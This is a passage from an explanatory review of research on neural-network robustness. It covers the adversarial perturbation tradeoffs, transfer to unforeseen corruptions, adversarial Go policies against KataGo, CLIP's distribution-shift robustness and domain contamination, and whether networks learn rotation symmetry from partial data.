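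In their example, the label is +1 or −1. An input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is a constant divided by √d. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all d weak features predicts it well. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sum for a positive example has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

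An L-infinity attacker who can move each feature by 2η = 0.04 cannot flip the strong feature, but can lower the mean of the sum from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change the sum by at most 2, but can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the L-infinity attack, and one that relies on the sum withstands the L1 attack.

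No classifier can withstand both attacks. Suppose the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of a positive example, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a negative one. In both cases the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The two attacked examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is correct for one must be wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

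Photographs do not have the structure of this example, and people cope with both kinds of change. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller conflict. Networks trained on several kinds of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each kind than networks trained on that kind alone. The loss was greater on MNIST when training included L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks (an L2 attack limits the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture). Robust accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the network had learned to give misleading gradients, which attacks such as PGD follow. The network therefore looked robust until the researchers used attacks that do not need gradients.

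Combining attacks can also fool a network that handles each one alone. Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker L-infinity perturbation with a smaller rotation and shift, and the combination caused more errors than either attack at full strength. Combining L1 and L-infinity perturbations had no such effect on CIFAR-10.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured transfer to attacks that look less alike. They used 100 classes from ImageNet and six attacks that the defender had not trained on: L1 changes, elastic warping, altered JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. They optimised the details of the fog or snowflakes to do the most harm. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divided by the sum of the best accuracies they could reach by training against that attack. A score of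 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Mean score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

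Moderate L-infinity training triples the mean score against the unforeseen attacks. Stronger L-infinity training raises the score against L-infinity attacks but lowers it against the unforeseen ones. L2 training transfers better, but even it reaches only about half the score of models trained against each specific attack.

Whether protection appears to transfer can depend on the strength of the test attack. Kang and colleagues took a network trained on L2 attacks and tested it on elastic warping. The network seemed well protected against slight warping, but its accuracy collapsed when the warping was strong.

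### Do natural perturbations protect against attacks?

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) report in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* that training on everyday changes also protects against attacks, which could let engineers skip adversarial training. They trained networks on elastic warping, occlusion, waves, Gaussian noise, blur or faded colours, then tested them on adversarial examples. The attack had lowered the original networks' accuracy by 10 points. Training on natural perturbations restored all of the lost accuracy on two datasets, one of birds and one of cars, and all but 2 or 3 points on two others. Laugros and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that robustness to natural perturbations and robustness to adversarial ones are independent.

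Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each team chose the size of the perturbations. They adjusted every perturbation, natural or adversarial, until it lowered the original network's accuracy by the same 10 points, whereas Laugros and colleagues drew the size of their attacks at random from a fixed range. Matching perturbations by damage may not make the comparison fair, because an attacker needs only a minute change to cause as much damage as a large natural perturbation.

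A follow-up by Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, shows how small the attack's changes were. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared difference between clean and altered images was 0.02 for the attack, compared with 54.31 for elastic warping and 602.61 for waves. If these figures refer to the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, the attack moved a typical pixel by about 0.14 of a level, less than an ordinary image file can record. Laugros and colleagues used attacks of between 0.01 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 1 to 13 levels.

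The two teams' findings can both be right, because they tested attacks of very different strengths. Rusak and colleagues report a case in between. Under an L-infinity attack of about a quarter of a level, Gaussian noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, while an adversarially trained network reached 58.5%. Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had no measurable robustness to AutoAttack at 8 levels. Training on natural perturbations seems to move the decision boundary slightly further from the pictures, which is enough to stop the weakest attacks.

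The results may also depend on which network the attack targeted. In the 2021 study, a network trained on several natural perturbations scored 1.63 points above the original network's clean accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.38 points above it on attacked ones. The attack lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 0.25 points. This could reflect real robustness to a tiny change, but we would also expect a small drop if the attack had targeted the original network instead of the retrained one.

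Training on adversarial attacks protects against natural corruptions no more reliably than the reverse. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, against 39.2% for an ordinary one, with especially large losses on fog and low contrast. Gulshad and colleagues also found that adversarial training made most natural perturbations more harmful. Other teams reported gains on smaller datasets, and Kang and colleagues found better resistance to warping and JPEG changes on the 100 classes they tested. A network can therefore become more robust to one corruption and less robust to another, so its average score depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

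### Same data, same accuracy, different networks

Even with the training data and method fixed, how well a network handles unfamiliar pictures depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training pictures.

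The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about one network in twenty scores below 15% or above 24.5% on these pictures. The standard deviation varied with the type of corruption and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

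D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that every truck in a training set has large wheels and stands on a road. One network may come to rely on the wheels and another on the road, and both will label ordinary trucks correctly, but they will label a truck on a ferry differently. An engineer can find out which network they have only by testing it on pictures where one cue appears without the other.

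Averaging over many corruptions hides much of this variation. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, the average ImageNet-C error for basic augmentation varied by only about 0.4 points between runs. That makes the average suitable for comparing training methods, but a company deploys a single network, which may handle pixelation considerably worse than the average suggests.

### Go positions that self-play rarely produces

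A fixed dataset limits all of these image networks, but KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can always generate more training data by playing against itself. It became far stronger than the best human players. Self-play is also a form of adversarial training, since each side looks for moves that beat the other.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that strong players seldom create. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to win in the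 same way without a computer's help.

KataGo's self-play could in principle have produced these positions, so they were within the support of its training distribution. But neither side had a reason to play toward them, and more games of the same kind would have produced few of them. KataGo's developers therefore added such positions to its training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The updated KataGo defended well against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the latest KataGo. After repeated rounds of this, a fresh attacker still won 81% of games against the final version. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches,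 with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker won 78% of games against the transformer version.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. After the developers' update, the training data included such positions, but KataGo had learned to handle only the versions it had trained on, not the general rule for when such a ring is in danger.

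## Do web-scale datasets produce robustness to new kinds of image, or do they already contain them?

Most of the image networks described so far trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, whose pictures are nearly all photographs, and such networks do badly on drawings. In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It recognised sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks that did equally well on photographs. The web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP may have done better because it had trained on them. Many researchers instead took the result as out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning that training on enough varied data had taught the network to recognise objects in styles it had never seen.

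### How CLIP works

An ImageNet classifier learns from labels, so people have to sort every training picture into one of 1,000 classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead trained a model called CLIP on online pictures and the text that already accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length so that a picture can be compared with a caption. Training repeats four steps.

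1. Take a batch of N pictures with their captions.
2. Compute a similarity score s(i, j) for every picture i and every caption j.
3. Turn the scores for picture i into probabilities over the captions, q(j | i) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k), and do the same for each caption over the pictures.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks to raise the probabilities of the true pairs.

For zero-shot classification, CLIP computes the same score for one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a fox", and chooses the class whose phrase scores highest.

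OpenAI's page announcing CLIP compares a large CLIP network with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same accuracy on ImageNet's test images.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds | 32.6% | 72.3% |
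| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabels | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a close relative of that network was bound to do badly on them. The other rows don't have this bias.

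### Effective robustness

A network that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on unfamiliar pictures too, so a higher score on sketches does not by itself show that a network copes better with the change of style. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this. They plotted many ImageNet-trained networks, with accuracy on the ordinary test along one axis and accuracy on a shifted test along the other. The networks fall close to a line, which gives the shifted accuracy β(a) that one would expect from a network with ordinary accuracy a. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above that line:

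ρ(f) = (accuracy of f on the shifted test) − β(accuracy of f on the ordinary test).

If ResNet-101 lies on the line, CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points on ImageNetV2, 35 on sketches and 51 on renditions.

Training on a random half of a dataset lowers both accuracies, but they stay on the same line, so the network's effective robustness remains about zero. Adding more pictures from the same source raises both accuracies along that line. The size of CLIP's training set therefore cannot explain its robustness unless the extra pictures differ in kind from ImageNet's.

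### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and people suspected that learning from language had made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

The researchers first tested whether training on captions made the models more robust. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on these pictures with the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with class labels. On most of the shifted tests, both networks fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Giving the caption-trained network a text encoder that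 OpenAI had already trained on its 400 million image-caption pairs raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on these ImageNet captions lacked the robustness of OpenAI's models, typically losing more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted tests.

In a reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues removed nearly all the language from training. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP does become more robust. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar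 effective robustness.

The other possible explanations accounted for little of CLIP's robustness. Changing the phrases that describe the classes sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the network less accurate overall. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Training on ImageNet with other contrastive methods, which like CLIP's teach a network to give matching items similar representations, produced little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

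That conclusion is consistent with two explanations of CLIP's robustness. Training on varied pictures may teach a network features that also work on styles it has not seen. Or the training distribution may already include the test styles, in which case sketches were never out-of-distribution for CLIP. In both cases the robustness comes from the training distribution, but we would expect CLIP to cope with a style missing from the web only in the first.

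### Deleting the closest training pictures

The simplest form of the second explanation is that the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). Because OpenAI's dataset is private, they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They measured how alike two pictures are by comparing the numbers that an existing CLIP model computes for each.

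About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION-400M. It correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates there and 35% of those that had nothing similar.

The researchers then removed the advantage. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures, with duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was, so the remaining web pictures were no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. Then they trained CLIP again from scratch.

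Deleting the 8.3 million training pictures closest to ImageNet-Sketch and retraining CLIP lowered its accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million pictures and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. When the procedure was applied to six test sets at once, removing 12.4 million pictures, the retrained network still scored 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get only about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP originally scored about 36 points higher than that, and deleting the pictures closest to the sketches reduced its lead by about 5 points.

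Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. But the procedure deletes a picture only if it resembles a test picture in both subject and style. If the test set has a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes sketches of very similar dogs but keeps sketches of teapots. The researchers said they were not measuring performance on a truly new style. To do that, they would have had to find every sketch in the collection, and they doubted that anyone could fairly decide whether, for instance, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as one.

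### Deleting a whole style

A year later, some of the same researchers drew the boundary between domains anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of CLIP's performance comes from domain contamination. Training data are contaminated in this sense when they include the same kind of image as a supposedly new test set, even if they contain no duplicates of the test images.

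1. They labelled 19,000 random pictures from the 200-million-picture version of LAION, and 12,000 from the test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The criterion was texture. A picture that keeps fine texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture, such as a sketch, painting or graphic, counts as a rendition. Collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases are ambiguous.
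2. They trained classifiers to make this distinction, and made them strict enough that 98% of the pictures assigned to a class really belonged to it, judging by a validation sample.
3. They ran the classifiers over the whole collection. This gave 57 million natural pictures (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). The strict classifiers left the other 64% unassigned.
4. They removed misplaced pictures from the test sets too, because several rendition tests contained photographs and the reverse.
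5. They trained CLIP from scratch on natural pictures only, on mixtures, and on random samples of LAION of equal size.

They also ran their classifiers on the 187 million training pictures left after the 2023 experiment deleted near-copies of images in all six tests. At least 6.4% of these pictures were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the deletions, so the experiment had left most of the renditions in place.

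All the networks in the table trained on 57 million pictures. The accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered it by less than a point on natural pictures. The random sample did almost as well on renditions, although only an estimated 8 to 14% of it, or about 5 to 8 million pictures, were renditions. It also had many ambiguous pictures, which may have helped. So the first few million renditions seem to matter far more than the next few million. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern for the number of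 examples of a concept.

The result does not seem to depend on the size of the training set within the range tested, 4 million to 57 million pictures. Across that range, a network trained only on natural pictures was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random sample of LAION of the same size. On natural tests, it was about as accurate or slightly better.

Even 17.8% may be too high. On a second held-out sample, only 95% of the pictures that the classifier labeled natural were natural. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million would not be natural, and any renditions among them would have helped the network.

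### What the photographs still contribute

Random guessing among the hundreds of classes in these tests would be right less than 1% of the time, so a network trained almost entirely on photographs has learned something that carries over to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also gradually added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes. Networks that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Networks evidently learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings, though they learn them much more efficiently from renditions.

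The 2024 experiment also leaves part of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs, the network trained on natural pictures had the same effective robustness as networks trained on unfiltered LAION, so sketches in the training data cannot explain the robustness on these datasets. The web may contain more photographs from odd angles and in odd settings than ImageNet does, which would be another kind of domain contamination, but nobody has yet filtered out such photographs and retrained the network.

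The 2023 and 2024 results fit together if CLIP can combine a style and an object that mostly appeared separately in its training data. After the 2023 deletions, a network could still learn what sketches look like from sketches of teapots and what dogs look like from photographs, and then recognise a sketched dog. When the whole style was missing, the photographs alone were not enough. Combining styles and objects in this way would be generalisation, though of a narrower kind than CLIP's first results suggested. The 2023 study raised the idea as an open question, and neither experiment tests it directly, because neither removed every sketch of one kind of object while keeping the other sketches.

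Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only one network design, a small vision transformer called ViT-B/32, on at most 57 million pictures, and studied only one change of style. They argue that the result should hold more widely, because the ratio of 0.4 was stable across the dataset sizes they tested and Fang and colleagues had found that network design matters little for effective robustness. That is reasonable, but OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many pictures, and some later models on hundreds of times as many. Settling the question would require training on billions of pictures that include no drawings.

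### Larger datasets and larger models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 existing image models without retraining them. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures with random changes of colour and brightness, two families of overlaid geometric masks, and manipulations with other objects. They also used the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R, which made six categories in all. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly at first and wrongly after the change, averaged over these categories.

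The researchers call all of these attacks, but none uses a model's gradients to search for the most harmful change. The results therefore provide little evidence about the worst-case perturbations that adversarial training is meant to resist.

Across the 36 models, the attack success rate followed

rate (in %) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training pictures),

so a tenfold increase in data went with a fall of about 3.2 points. The formula gives 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million pictures and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. A similar fit for model size gave a fall of 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights.

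For a rate of 10%, setting the formula equal to 10 gives log₁₀(pictures) = 45.53 / 3.16 ≈ 14.4, or about 250 trillion pictures. That is more than 10,000 times the largest training set in the study.

This number is only an illustration of how slowly the line falls. Models with more training data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59), so the formula credits data with some of the benefit of size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

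rate (in %) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 × log₁₀(weights).

With this change to the formula, ten times as much data lowers the rate by less than half a percentage point. A model with a billion weights would need about 10^32 pictures to reach the 10% target, instead of 10^14. Neither number should be treated as a forecast, because a reasonable change to the formula multiplies the answer by 10^18.

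One of the 36 models, DINOv2-G, had already almost reached the target, with a rate of 10.3% after training without labels on 142 million selected images. The SigLIP models, trained on 155 times as many web images, nearly matched it. Swinv2-L reached 16.8% with 14 million images, while many CLIP models did worse than the size of their datasets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of data can matter more than volume. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training method, and DINOv2-G is larger than any of the CLIP models tested. Among CLIP models of the same design, more data almost always helped.

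Even the small benefit of data is hard to interpret, because the larger datasets in this comparison usually differ from the smaller ones in content as well as size. ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, makes up a sixth of the average, and a web collection of billions of pictures contains many millions of renditions. Some of the gain that the first formula attributes to dataset size may therefore come from domain contamination.

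The same team also ran a controlled experiment in which they continued training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with geometric masks on half of the pictures. The network learned to cope with masks of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not with masks in new colours.

People handled the masks better than any model they were compared with. Six participants sorted masked pictures into ten classes with no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the densest masks. At that level, the best models mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that people got right. The exact margin is uncertain because the test used six people and 25 pictures per level. The researchers had also chosen a mask they knew was among the hardest for some of the models.

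### Tests built to lie outside web data

A benchmark whose images are absent from ImageNet may still be familiar to a model trained on web-scale data. This matters particularly for CLIP, because *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP has an advantage over standard models on natural shifts, such as sketches and new photographs, but generally not on the paper's other tests.

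LAION-C, a set of artificial distortions by Li and colleagues, is intended to test models on images unlike those on the web. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The rest imitate digital glitches, cover the picture with shapes or stickers, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of pictures, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. This shows that LAION-C's pictures are less typical of the web than ImageNet-C's, but it doesn't show that the web contains no such pictures. The difficulty of LAION-C for models is weaker evidence that its pictures are unfamiliar, because models can find pictures difficult for other reasons.

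To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified, the researchers further trained a large CLIP-based model, pre-trained on two billion LAION pictures, on the same distortions. The task has 16 classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
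| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The model averaged 57% over the six distortions before the extra training and 88% after it. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for a gain of roughly 30 points, but web-scale training had not taught the model to use it. Li and colleagues warn that the retrained model probably uses cues that people would not, so the second column is an upper limit rather than a reasonable target.

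Still, 57% is far above guessing. The best of the 58 models tested clearly beat the best of 19 people on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly matched them on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. If web-trained models had only memorised familiar kinds of picture, they should have done much worse. Li and colleagues take the result as a sign of real progress on unexpected input. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 finding on renditions than with the masks of the ETH Zurich study, whose participants had unlimited viewing time instead of 2.5 seconds. One possible reason is that a distorted photograph still has patches of the original texture, whereas a line drawing has none. The models also made different mistakes from the people, and Li and colleagues think the models used the background as well as the object.

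Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most current commercial models, so they cannot search it for a test's distortions. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to work around this limit for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They used CLIP-like models to score how strongly a picture supports the name of each object in it. They built the test from objects with weak scores, typically those incidental to the scene or unusual in form, after some human checking. It has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 18,000 concern objects to which several scoring models all gave weak scores.

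Ten leading vision-language models did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, even though the objects belong to common categories. Lin and colleagues argue that training gives little weight to objects outside the main subject of a picture, so a model may have seen many cups and still miss one at the edge of a table. If they are right, the training data contain these objects but the models don't learn to notice them. However, they chose the questions, much as ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen, because models related to those being tested had trouble with them, and this selection by itself explains some of the drop in accuracy.

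## Can a network learn a symmetry that its data show only in part?

The CLIP experiments left open whether a network can transfer what it learned about a style from teapots to dogs. Researchers can test this kind of transfer more directly with rotation, because a program can generate a picture at every angle and leave out the angles they choose. Suppose nine of the ten digits appear in training at every angle, and the tenth appears at every angle except upright. A person who had noticed that rotating a digit never changes its label would easily recognize the upright tenth digit, but a network might not make the same inference.

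### Nine complete digits and one with a gap

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ran this experiment on MNIST handwritten digits.

1. Copy every picture at N evenly spaced angles. With N = 8, the copies are 45 degrees apart.
2. Choose one digit, such as 5, and set aside all its upright pictures.
3. Train on 90% of the remaining pictures. Test on the other 10%, and separately on the upright 5s.

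They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one, and used three network designs. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and a vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches.

With eight angles, all three did about as well on the ordinary test pictures as on the training pictures, but much worse on the missing upright digits. Perin and Deny trained them for more than 1,000 passes through the data to look for grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, but the longer training did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually as they added more angles, and the networks recognised it reliably once the angles were close enough together. With 36 angles, for example, the training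 set contains 5s tilted by only 10 degrees.

Some of the errors are reasonable. When the upright 9s are missing, the training set still contains upside-down 6s, which look like them. But most digits don't look like a different digit when turned upside down.

### Why nearby examples matter

Perin and Deny explain the failure using the known result that, as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a much simpler method. Kernel regression uses a fixed function k(x, x′), called the kernel, to measure how similar two inputs are. Its prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs, with the weights chosen so that the predictions on the training inputs match their labels. For a wide network, the architecture determines the kernel, and training does not change it.

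The calculation is simple for a rotated digit and a fully connected network, because the similarity between two versions of the digit depends only on the angle between them. In a square table K of these similarities, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, which makes K a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors are waves around the circle of angles, and the eigenvalue λₖ measures how readily the kernel produces a wave with k cycles.

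Now take two digits with labels +1 and −1, and suppose that their versions alternate around the circle. The labels then run +1, −1, +1, −1, which is the fastest wave that 2N points can carry, with N cycles. If we remove one point, train on the rest and predict the missing label, the error for any kernel is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of all labels and i is the missing point. Because y is one of the waves, K⁻¹y is simply y/λ_N. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λₖ over all the frequencies. The size of the error is therefore

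error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λₖ).

The prediction is the true label multiplied by (1 − error), so it has the right sign only if the error is below 1. Most kernels favour smooth functions, which makes λ_N small and the error large. Moving the two classes further apart reduces the error by raising λ_N. Adding more angles also reduces it, because the added frequencies have very small eigenvalues, which raise the average in the error's denominator.

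### Two circles of points

Perin and Deny illustrate the formula with two circles of radius 1 that face each other like the two ends of a drum. One circle carries N red points (+1) and the other N blue points (−1). Seen from the end of the drum, each blue point is halfway between two neighboring red points. Let the similarity between two points be e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them.

Take four points on each circle and a gap of 0.5 between the circles. A point's similarity to the points one, two, three and four steps around the drum is 0.434, 0.135, 0.026 and 0.018. The eigenvalue of the fastest wave is

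λ₄ = 1 − 2(0.434) + 2(0.135) − 2(0.026) + 0.018 ≈ 0.37,

so 1/λ₄ is about 2.70. The average of 1/λₖ over all eight frequencies is 1.51. The error is 2.70 / 1.51 = 1.79, and the prediction for a missing red point is 1 − 1.79 = −0.79, which is blue. The table gives the result for other arrangements.

| Points on each circle | Gap between circles | Prediction for a missing red point (true value +1) |
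|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +0.60 |
| 16 | 0.5 | +1.00 |

In every row, a plane halfway between the circles would separate the colours, and the data would look the same after a turn from one red point to the next. Kernel regression uses neither fact. In the first row, the missing point's closest neighbours are blue (0.91 away, compared with 1.41 for the closest reds), so kernel regression wrongly predicts blue. With 16 points on each circle, the closest neighbours are red (0.39 away, compared with 0.54 for the closest blues), and it correctly predicts red.

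Real digits do not alternate so neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity table along its diagonals to make it circulant. They admit that nothing justifies this step in advance, but the formula still predicted the exact kernel error well for pairs of digits turned to eight angles, and it roughly matched the errors of trained networks of ordinary width. They also extended it to all ten digits, with 13 original pictures of each. As they added angles, the predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained network rose together, without the sudden improvement we would expect if the network had learned the general rule. They conclude that conventional networks succeed on a missing pose when similar enough examples are nearby, but have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in.

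### How far the theory reaches

The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The theory assumes that the kernel, the network's measure of similarity, stays fixed, but in a real network it changes during training. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that networks learn symmetries under other conditions, such as deeper designs, other starting weights or larger datasets. One of their own networks, a convolutional network that averages its filter responses over the whole picture, is a partial exception. It made remarkably small errors on pairs of rotated digits, although its design guarantees invariance only to shifts. They suspect that rotated copies of a digit share enough local detail for this network to match them.

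Kernels that adapt to the task can behave differently from fixed ones. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) tested such kernels on addition modulo 61, which is like adding hours on a 61-hour clock. When the training set consisted of complete mirror-image pairs and the test set consisted of examples that are their own mirror images, test accuracy was near zero. Removing one random training example raised it to 98%. If accuracy depended only on how many similar training examples were nearby, removing one should not help.

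The clearest counterexample is a small transformer that Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained to sort three-dimensional objects into ten categories, with each object given as a list of points in space (*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*). They applied only small rotations, shifts and changes of size during training, but the network remained largely invariant when they tested it on larger ones. For rotations and reflections, its accuracy was only slightly below that of PointNet, which has special modules that can learn to turn an object to a standard orientation. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling the results, did far worse with the same training.

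The transformer succeeds because its structure suits rotation. It compares points xᵢ and xⱼ through a score of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where training sets the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the points, which does not change when the whole object rotates. Training therefore only has to find a simple setting of B that works for every rotation. After training on 16 rotated copies of each object, the network's scores for new objects barely changed as the objects rotated. For a transformer that processes images, no such simple setting exists, because rotating an image moves pixels from one patch to another. Even with points in space, the network needed many more examples for transformations that change angles, such as shearing.

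This experiment also differs from the one with digits in that every category had the same range of rotations. It shows that a network can extend a symmetry to larger angles, but not that it can transfer a symmetry from classes that show it fully to a class that shows it only in part.

### Small shifts and tilts

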